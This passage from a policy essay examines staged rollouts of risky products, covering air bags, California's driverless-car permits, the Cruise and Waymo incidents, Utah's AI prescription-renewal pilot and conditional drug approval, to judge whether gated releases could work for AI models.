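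NHTSA warned parents about infant seats and air bags in 1991, before it had confirmed any child's death, and in January 1996 it helped form a coalition that promoted seat belts and back-seat travel for children. But the legal quota rose on fixed dates, regardless of the deaths. Under a law that Congress passed in 1991, 95% of each manufacturer's new cars needed air bags for both the driver and the front passenger from September 1996, and all of them did a year later. Buyers also wanted air bags, so manufacturers had for years been installing them sooner than the law required.

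NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) allowed manufacturers to install weaker air bags quickly. Until then, each model had to pass a 30 mph barrier crash with an unbelted dummy. The new rule temporarily let manufacturers use an easier test, in which a sled jerks the vehicle backwards without crashing it. The agency was trying to preserve the benefit of air bags. By February 1997 it estimated that they had saved 1,828 people, including 189 passengers, while passenger bags had killed 38 children and two adults. Some safety groups opposed the change because they expected more adults to die with weaker bags.

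The early results were good. According to NHTSA, model-year 1998 vehicles had 0.48 air bag deaths per million registered vehicles in their first 27 months on the road, compared with 1.43 for 1996–97 models. Changes in behaviour account for part of this decline. In cars with passenger bags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

The lasting remedy was the advanced air bag rule of 2000, which had its own phase-in. From September 2003, a rising share of vehicles had to either switch off the passenger bag when a young child was present or inflate it gently enough to avoid serious injury. Manufacturers now had to test with dummies representing infants, children and small women as well as average men. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no air bag deaths among children in vehicles from model year 2004 or later.

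This rule also contained the closest thing to a gate in any of these schedules. NHTSA did not know whether manufacturers could protect unbelted adults in faster crashes without endangering children again. It therefore set the maximum speed for the unbelted test at 25 mph on an interim basis, planned several years of data collection, and promised a final decision after public comment. The evidence would affect how demanding the test became, but the increase in the share of vehicles with advanced air bags did not depend on it.

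A gate on passenger airbags in 1993 might have saved many children. Passenger airbags had killed 184 children by the end of 2008, and 157 of them were in vehicles from model years 1994 to 1997, built after the first confirmed death and before the redesign. But stopping passenger airbags altogether would also have led to deaths, since NHTSA estimated that they had saved 807 people by March 2000. It would probably have been sensible to keep selling them while introducing less forceful designs sooner and fitting more cut-off switches. Officials might not have done even this in 1993 on the strength of one death.

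### Truck brakes and Takata inflators

The 1975 standard for truck air brakes concerned a much more frequent kind of failure. It required new trucks and trailers to stop within set distances without locking their wheels, which in practice meant installing antilock systems. The standard did not phase in by percentage, and operators soon complained that the antilock systems were unreliable on the road. Truck manufacturers and others sued, and in *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978) a federal appeals court struck down the central stopping and wheel-lock requirements. The court held that NHTSA needed better evidence that the systems were reliable in actual use before it could enforce those requirements.

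Faults this common would probably have shown up among a few thousand trucks. The court's ruling had the same effect as a gate, but it came only after three years of sales and a lawsuit. NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on medium and heavy vehicles again until 1995, and the risk of such a delay is a reason advocates of a new technology may also want a careful start.

Takata's air bag inflators deteriorated too slowly for a phase-in to catch the defect. Their ammonium nitrate-based propellant could break down over years of heat and humidity. In a crash it might then burn too fast and burst the metal housing, spraying fragments at the people in the car. Recalls covered about 67 million inflators in the United States. The stability-control phase-in went from 55% to 100% in three years, but many Takata inflators took much longer than that to become dangerous. A small first stage would have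 helped only if it had lasted as long as the deterioration, or if engineers had artificially aged the inflators beforehand.

### Comparing vehicles with and without a device

Researchers can measure a device's effect while some vehicles have it and others don't. For instance, they can compare the same model before and after the manufacturer added stability control, using crashes the system could not affect to estimate how much each group was on the road. Suppose the older cars had 500 single-vehicle crashes for every 1,000 crashes the system could not affect, and the newer ones had 330. The system would then appear to have prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes.

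NHTSA estimated that reduction for passenger cars from its crash studies. It estimated a 59% reduction for sport utility vehicles, and even larger reductions in rollovers. The evidence came from vehicles that manufacturers had equipped voluntarily before the phase-in began. This voluntary adoption worked as an informal trial, and the results helped persuade the agency to require the system. NHTSA declined to require a related technology, roll stability control, because too little data existed to judge it.

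The same method can be used to measure harm, as it was when the redesigned 1998 air bags were compared with first-generation bags. In crash data through 2004, children seated in front of the redesigned bags had a 45% lower overall risk of death in frontal crashes than children seated in front of first-generation bags. One weakness is that people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully or seat their children differently.

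The experience with vehicles therefore supports, with qualifications, the second premise, that a limited stage reveals enough failures. Passenger air bags killed fewer than one child per million vehicle-years, yet investigators confirmed a case when only about 1% of the fleet had them, though that 1% was still two million vehicles. Product cycles and the years cars stay on the road also did more to slow the spread of air bags than any legal limit did. NHTSA estimated that only 82% of vehicles on the road would have driver air bags in 2009, about twenty years after the first phase-in ended. An AI model can reach all its users in a day, so a developer or a law would have to create the early period of limited use that cars go through anyway.

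Phase-ins give much less support to the fourth premise, that a finding changes the next stage. Almost four years passed between the first confirmed death of a child and the new crash test, and in that time the number of vehicles with passenger air bags grew more than fifteenfold. This is a strong reason for a legislature that wants stages to put a gate in the law. But phase-ins have no gates, so they provide no evidence about whether officials would use one well.

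## AI already released in legally required stages: driverless cars and prescription renewals

California requires companies to release driverless cars in stages. They must test with a driver and then without one before they can open a commercial service, and officials decide at each step whether to let them continue. Vehicle phase-ins do not require approval at each step, so California offers better evidence on the fourth premise, that a bad finding changes the next stage. Utah began a smaller scheme in January 2026 for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

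### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and outlined them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table gives the requirements for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need ten times as many test miles.

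| Step | Who decides | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Trained test drivers with good records, and the means to pay damages |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment without a driver | DMV | Another 50,000 test miles without a driver, and a safety case |
| Passenger service | CPUC | A DMV permit and a passenger safety plan |

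The CPUC issues separate permits for rides with and without a safety driver. Each starts with a pilot in which the company cannot charge fares. The DMV's new rules did not change these requirements, according to an analysis by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The mileage requirement can catch only very frequent failures. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car probably crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. The DMV must therefore rely mainly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to help assess it. Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion.

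California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get new approval for seven kinds of change after deployment, including entering a new area or type of road, adding a vehicle model, changing the hours of operation and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. For an ordinary car, the company must also complete another 25,000 test miles for such a change. But the list leaves out adding more cars and updating the software, which both matter a great deal for catching failures. A company could win approval with 100 cars and a year later run 5,000 on different software without needing new approval.

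The DMV can still cut the size of a fleet after something goes wrong. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction or suspension, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, so officials don't have to wait until someone is hurt. To get a restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

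Companies with deployment permits must report crashes, and every quarter they must report their mileage and any driverless cars that got stuck. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous. These notices can reveal a failure before it causes a crash.

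### The federal cap and crash reports

Companies don't need a federal permit to put a driverless car on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but some of those standards assume a human driver. A company that wants to leave out the brake pedal, for example, has to ask NHTSA for an exemption. Federal law limits these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months, for up to two years at a time.

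This cap does limit exposure, but it depends on the car's equipment rather than on how well its software drives. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has kept steering wheels and pedals in its cars, so the cap has never limited its fleet of more than 4,000. Amazon's Zoox builds a vehicle without them, and in July 2026 it received what Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls the first commercial exemption for a driverless car.

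The cap may soon matter less. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, as Popa reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would then need fewer exemptions, and there is no federal limit on the number of vehicles that don't need one. Techdirt also reported in September that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

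Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government. Under the June 2025 version, they must report serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones monthly. California copied that version into its own rules, so companies would still have to send the state the same reports if NHTSA withdrew the order.

The order covers crashes, so it misses a car that drives into a fire scene without hitting anything. NHTSA has begun to pay more attention to such behaviour. In July 2026 its head told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). San Francisco's fire department had complained about the same pattern three years earlier. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at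 Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration was also working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

### The Cruise suspension of 2023

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, each asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected. The fire department had recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. On 10 August the CPUC voted three to one to approve both requests. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, voted in favour but acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

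A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still struck her, then stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

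Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met DMV officials the next day, but they did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had meant to show the dragging on video rather than describe it, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with playback. The DMV said it had seen only the first part of the video. It learned about the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

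Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. Its crash report to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The first premise clearly held, since testing had missed the fault, but the second held partly by luck. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of even one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%.

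The third premise failed because Cruise held the most important evidence and did not volunteer it, although the crash was public within hours. California's 2026 rules give the DMV more power to demand video and sensor data, and they allow immediate suspension of a company that misrepresents safety information. But the recording they require covers at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and what Cruise left out happened afterwards, so officials would still have to know to ask for it.

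The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. The DMV stopped the service eleven days after it received the full video, much faster than the response to the air bag deaths. But the CPUC had widened access in August despite evidence of a different problem. Waiting would have reduced the number of miles in which the dragging fault could hurt someone, though it would not have revealed the fault in advance.

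### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo has far more experience on the road than Cruise had. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). This is the company's own comparison, but the difference is large, and injury crashes are common enough to measure over that distance. Keeping such cars off the road therefore leads to more injuries, which bears on the fifth premise.

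Particular faults have recurred even though the average crash rate is low. The table lists some that led to recalls or federal investigations. The last column shows how many vehicles each recall or investigation covered, which is a rough guide to the size of the fleet at the time.

| Failure | When it appeared | Stage | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop | 2025–26 | Safety monitor in the driver's seat, Texas | 223 |
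| Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck | December 2023 | Driverless service, Phoenix | 444 |
| A Waymo car hit a utility pole | May 2024 | Driverless service, Phoenix | 672 |
| A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | October 2023 | Driverless deployment, San Francisco | 950 |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | 2025–26 | Driverless service, Atlanta and Austin | 2,895 |
| Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones | May 2026 | Driverless service on freeways | Nearly 4,000 |
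| Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes | October–November 2026 | Driverless service on freeways | 4,488 |

Only Avride's failures appeared while a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury. Avride recalled its fleet in August 2026. This is close to how an early stage should ideally work, although the monitors evidently did not prevent the crashes.

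The table probably understates how useful testing with a driver is, because a fault that engineers fix after a test driver takes over may never lead to a recall. But the table does show that many serious faults appear only once the driver is removed, and that several were already in thousands of cars by the time regulators dealt with them.

The freeway failures are the best test of California's required stages. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, which led to restrictions in California and a recall in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Waymo made changes and resumed freeway rides, but the problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls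 On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of these incidents.

On 9 November, the three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited an imminent hazard to construction workers and said the earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incidents.

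Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). City-street service continued. The California order covers driverless testing as well as commercial rides, but EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists would continue. In effect, Waymo returned to the first step for freeways while keeping its permit for everything else. Regulators disrupt a service much less when they can restrict part of it than when they can only allow or stop all of it.

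On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had fixed the second problem before it filed the recall, but at the end of the month it had no final remedy for the first.

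This record supports the second and third premises for failures that are frequent and easy to see. The fourth premise held only on the second attempt. The DMV acted within two days of the last incidents, but service had resumed after May with a fix that did not work. Waymo's fix for the school bus problem may also have failed. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November into whether that earlier software recall had worked, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had installed the fix.

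To pass a gate, a company should therefore have to show that a repair works on the road. Waymo's eleven autumn incidents in 40 days give an idea of how much driving that would take. If incidents occur independently, about 11 days without one, at the same amount of freeway driving per day, would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by at least 90% would take about 109 days without an incident. It would actually take longer, because three of the incidents happened together and Waymo would presumably restart with fewer cars.

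### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Deaths are much harder to assess than closed lanes because they are so rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving it would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the calculation behind the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which the cars would have around 96 deaths if they were as dangerous as human drivers.

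Fleets have grown faster than critics of driverless cars might have expected in 2016. At RAND's assumed pace, Waymo's 4,488 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in under fifteen weeks, though in practice they also have to charge, park and wait for passengers. Waymo's safety analysis covers 270 million miles, just under RAND's 275 million.

However, they do not pass RAND's test, because it requires zero deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Two deaths raise the required distance to about 578 million miles. An analyst could exclude crashes that the Waymo car did nothing to cause, but would then have to exclude similar crashes from the human figures.

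Driverless cars' injury rate can be tested much sooner than their death rate. At the rate RAND used, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Regulators could use injury crashes as an early indicator, but a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes could still have a rare fault that kills.

Software updates complicate all these counts. RAND's calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but a company may change the software many times before driving 275 million miles. Adding the miles together is valid only if each version drives at least as well as the one before. If a regulator restarts the count with every update, the total may never get high enough. If a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and receives new software monthly, a month without a death would show only that the new version probably kills fewer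 than 15 people per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate.

A sensible compromise would still count miles driven before an update as evidence, but require companies to test each important update, first on recordings of past drives and then in a small part of the fleet. Waymo or any other company could do this voluntarily. California's rules do not require a new approval for these updates, so the most frequent kind of change to a driverless car bypasses the state's permit stages, much as CrowdStrike's configuration files bypassed its staged releases.

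New places and uses add to the problem. Hundreds of millions of miles driven mostly on city streets gave little evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane at night. Separate approval for each type of road therefore makes sense, but 25,000 extra test miles would probably include few unusual closures unless the company looked for them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is applying a similar approach to medicine. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic to pilot the company's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions. The pilot is a regulatory sandbox rather than a mandate, because Utah relaxed its rules for it.

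The system checks a patient's prescription history and asks about symptoms and side effects. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or, in uncertain cases, refer the patient to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes painkillers, injections and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. Reviewing each class separately is a good idea because the system might handle blood-pressure tablets well but make mistakes with antidepressants. Expert review can also find errors that patients would never notice or report, which strengthens the third premise.

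But 250 renewals is a small sample. If the doctors find no errors in a batch, they can conclude only that the error rate in that class is probably below 1.2% (by the rule of three). At that rate, 100,000 later renewals would contain 1,200 errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a batch of 250 has only a 22% chance of including one. Combining results from several classes can help find faults in the shared software, but not problems specific to one drug.

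The reviews also work best for mistakes visible in the record. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and nobody has tested them, the doctor may approve the same unsafe renewal as the AI. Finding that kind of harm would require following up with patients after they took the drug.

The 250 reviews can determine whether supervision should end only if someone decides how many errors, and of what severity, would prolong it. Utah said it would track safety, patients' access to medicines, their satisfaction and costs. Doctronic's best-known accuracy figure comes from a different task, before the pilot. Its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. The most informative figures for the pilot would be how many renewals the doctors changed in each class and how many patients later came to harm.

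## Conditional approval of drugs

In Utah's pilot, doctors check 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the AI system works alone. Clinical trials follow the same order, giving a drug to more people only after gathering evidence from a smaller group. Conditional approval reverses this order by allowing sale before proof. Only trials limit how many people can take the drug, although people often treat trials and conditional approval as one system of gradual release.

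### Clinical trials before sale

New drugs usually go through three phases of trials. The last column uses the rule of three to show how common a side effect could still be if nobody in that phase had it.

| Phase | Main question | Typical number of people | Highest likely rate after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 | 3–15% |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work? | 100–300 | 1–3% |
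| 3 | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? | 300–3,000 | 0.1–1% |

These rates assume that every patient in the trial takes the drug. In many trials half the patients get a placebo or another treatment, so the real limits are higher.

Regulators must give a company permission to begin trials, and they can halt a trial at any time. After each phase, the company decides whether the results justify a larger one. In large trials, an independent committee reviews the data as they come in and can recommend stopping early. About nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market. Companies drop some for business reasons, but many fail because they do not work or do too much harm, so these checks do stop products. Stopping is also easier at this stage because the company has no sales to lose yet and no patients outside the trial rely on the drug.

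### Accelerated approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. The FDA used the pathway 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026).

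The FDA sets deadlines for confirmatory trials. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017, found that the FDA allowed a median of 49 months. Companies often take longer. RAPS reported that in 2022, 104 approvals still lacked a completed trial, and 35 of those had passed their original completion date, some by five to twelve years. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, estimated that public insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

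Approval causes some of this delay. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial that may give them something else, and this can delay the evidence needed to justify wide access.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, after the FDA granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm even though its expert committee had voted against ordinary approval. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and it can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a trial will generally count as under way only once patients begin enrolling. As of May 2026, the FDA had still not published final guidance on the reformed pathway (Clinical Leader, 2026).

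### Conditional authorisation in the European Union

The European Commission grants conditional marketing authorisations on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four requirements: the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply full data later, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the value of having it now must exceed the risk from the missing data. The company also accepts "specific obligations", usually further trials, each with a due date.

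The main difference from the American system is that a European conditional authorisation expires each year unless the authorities renew it, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains. An American approval continues until the FDA ends it. The EU agreed on new medicines legislation in December 2025, but it is not expected to apply until 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

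### What the later trials found

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published the best-known study of American outcomes in the medical journal JAMA. They identified 129 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). They then examined the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which all had at least five years for a confirmatory trial. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

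That amounts to 20 uses with a proven benefit and 29 conversions, so the FDA converted at least nine without such proof. OncLive reports that the researchers relied on other published data for seven drugs with unfinished trials, which could have overstated the benefit.

Many confirmatory trials measured another surrogate. Of 48 conversions in the full group, 40% relied on overall survival and 44% on progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Nearly all the rest relied on tumour shrinkage, and in one case the FDA converted an approval despite a negative trial. Regulators sometimes have good reasons not to insist on survival data. For example, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides its effect on survival. But some patients take a fully approved drug that nobody has shown to help them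 live longer or better. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020 and found evidence of longer survival for 27, no such evidence for 30 and no answer yet for 33.

Larger American studies give similar conversion rates. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed every cancer use from 1992 to 2022, and *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covered all diseases. For Europe, the most useful recent study is *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont et al., 2026), which traced all 26 cancer drugs that received conditional authorisation in those years.

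| Group | Followed until | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 US cancer uses, 2013–17 | At least five years | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 167 US cancer uses, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 278 US approvals for all diseases, 1992–2021 | December 2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 26 EU cancer drugs, 2017–22 | March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

The European drugs had less time to reach an outcome, so the table does not show that Europe is more lenient. It does show that yearly expiry has not produced quick decisions. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues estimate a median of 4.46 years until conversion or withdrawal. In their list of due dates, four of the 14 drugs still on conditional authorisation had passed the last deadline set at approval, one by three years, yet the authorities had kept renewing them.

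The drugs entered the market on limited evidence. Of the 28 main studies behind the European authorisations, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. Safety data came from a median of about 410 patients. A side effect seen in none of 410 patients could still affect as many as one in 137, by the rule of three.

Early approval has also done a lot of good. It brought HIV drugs to patients sooner, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. A strict cap on the number of patients would have denied some of them that extra time, which counts against staging under the fifth premise.

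### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. The FDA approved it on 23 November 2004, based on first-year results from two trials designed to last two years. The drug cut relapses by 66% when taken alone and by 54% when added to Avonex, an existing MS drug. FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2006) reports that 1,617 MS patients had taken it by then, for a median of 20 months.

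In February 2005 Biogen Idec, the manufacturer of natalizumab (Tysabri), told the FDA that two patients in one of the continuing trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection, and that one had died. Both had taken natalizumab with Avonex for more than two years, according to the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*. Biogen suspended sales on 28 February, 97 days after approval. A review of trial patients found a third case, in someone with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut.

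About 7,000 people had received the drug commercially by then, but the warning came from the much smaller group in the trials. The commercial patients had received at most three monthly doses, and the risk of PML rises with length of treatment, especially after two years. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* later estimated the overall risk at about 4 in 1,000. If the risk had been that high from the start, there would have been a 99% chance of at least one case among the 1,100 MS patients who had taken the drug for a year or more before approval. No case appeared because most of them had not yet taken it for long enough.

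The trials therefore worked as a well-monitored early stage, but the FDA had allowed general sale before that stage was over. Earlier MS drugs had needed two years of data. If the FDA had required the same of natalizumab, the infections would probably have been discovered before anyone could buy it. But if the trials had stopped at approval, the danger might have gone unnoticed until thousands of commercial patients had taken the drug for years. At the later average risk, there would be about 29 cases among 7,000 long-term patients.

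Natalizumab returned in June 2006, after an expert committee voted unanimously to bring it back. FDA's *Natalizumab* (2006) explains that the drug was now meant to be used without other drugs that alter the immune system, mainly in patients whom other treatments had not helped. The restricted programme, TOUCH, registers every US patient, prescriber and infusion site. In *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, Jones and Katz describe a checklist of symptoms that staff complete before each infusion. If they find any warning sign, they withhold the infusion until the prescriber specifically approves it. If they do not return the checklist, the company generally sends no more of the drug for that patient. The prescriber must also renew the authorisation every six months.

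TOUCH gives the FDA the number of PML cases and the number of people treated, so the agency can calculate a rate. The records helped show that long treatment and earlier use of immune-suppressing drugs raise the risk. The programme still has gaps. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises it for not requiring doctors to test patients for antibodies to the virus that causes PML, or to report the results. Jones and Katz, who worked at the FDA, ended their presentation by asking whether the programme helps. The question is hard to answer because no American patients take the drug outside the programme for comparison.

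### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown better health or survival among the babies, and the FDA required a second trial to test whether the drug improved either. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* lists Makena as one of three drugs the agency approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers.

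The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. Its results, reported in 2019, showed no significant effect on early births or on the babies' health. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval. The manufacturer, which Covis Pharma soon acquired, asked for a hearing.

The hearing took place two years later. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) records that both sides agreed the trial had not confirmed a benefit. Covis argued that the women in that trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, and that most lived outside the United States. It had found signs of benefit in a higher-risk subgroup and wanted to keep selling the drug to such women while it ran another study. The FDA's drug centre replied that Covis had chosen this subgroup after seeing the results, and that a similar analysis of the first trial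 did not show the same pattern. It also pointed to known risks such as blood clots.

The expert committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit and 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the market during a new study. The FDA still had a choice, because under the law it "may withdraw" approval when a confirmatory trial fails but does not have to. It withdrew Makena on 6 April 2023, twelve years after approving it. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market. In 2011 it had ended one approved use of the cancer drug Avastin over the manufacturer's objections, but the drug itself remained approved.

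### Why natalizumab left sooner

The evidence against natalizumab was much easier to act on than the evidence against Makena. PML is so rare that two cases in one trial were alarming, whereas early births are common, so no single one could show that Makena had failed. Detecting its lack of benefit took a large trial, and people could still argue about whether that trial had enrolled the right women. A failure to help also creates less urgency than a death, even if it lasts much longer and affects many more people.

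Biogen's cooperation mattered just as much. The company suspended sales voluntarily, so the case does not show how quickly the FDA could have forced it to stop. It also had reason to cooperate because natalizumab worked well and might return to the market with better safeguards. Covis had no such prospect with Makena unless it could persuade the FDA to overlook the second trial.

The two drugs also had opposite defaults during the inquiry. Natalizumab stayed off the market until Biogen could justify its return, so delay cost the company money. Makena stayed on sale until the FDA finished its proceedings, so each month spent preparing for the hearing brought another month of sales. Congress's 2022 reforms did not apply to Makena because they exempted withdrawals already in progress.

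### Gates on products already on sale

Companies have contested an FDA proposal to withdraw an accelerated approval only three times. The table compares those cases with the recent withdrawal of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca, which Attobrah (2026) describes in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

| Drug and use | Company's response | Time to withdrawal |
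|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | Contested | 11 months from the FDA's proposal |
| Makena, early birth | Contested | 30 months from the FDA's proposal |
| Pepaxto, blood cancer | Contested, under the 2022 reforms | 7 months from the FDA's proposal |
| Zepzelca, small cell lung cancer | Agreed | Under 4 months from the announcement of the failed trial |

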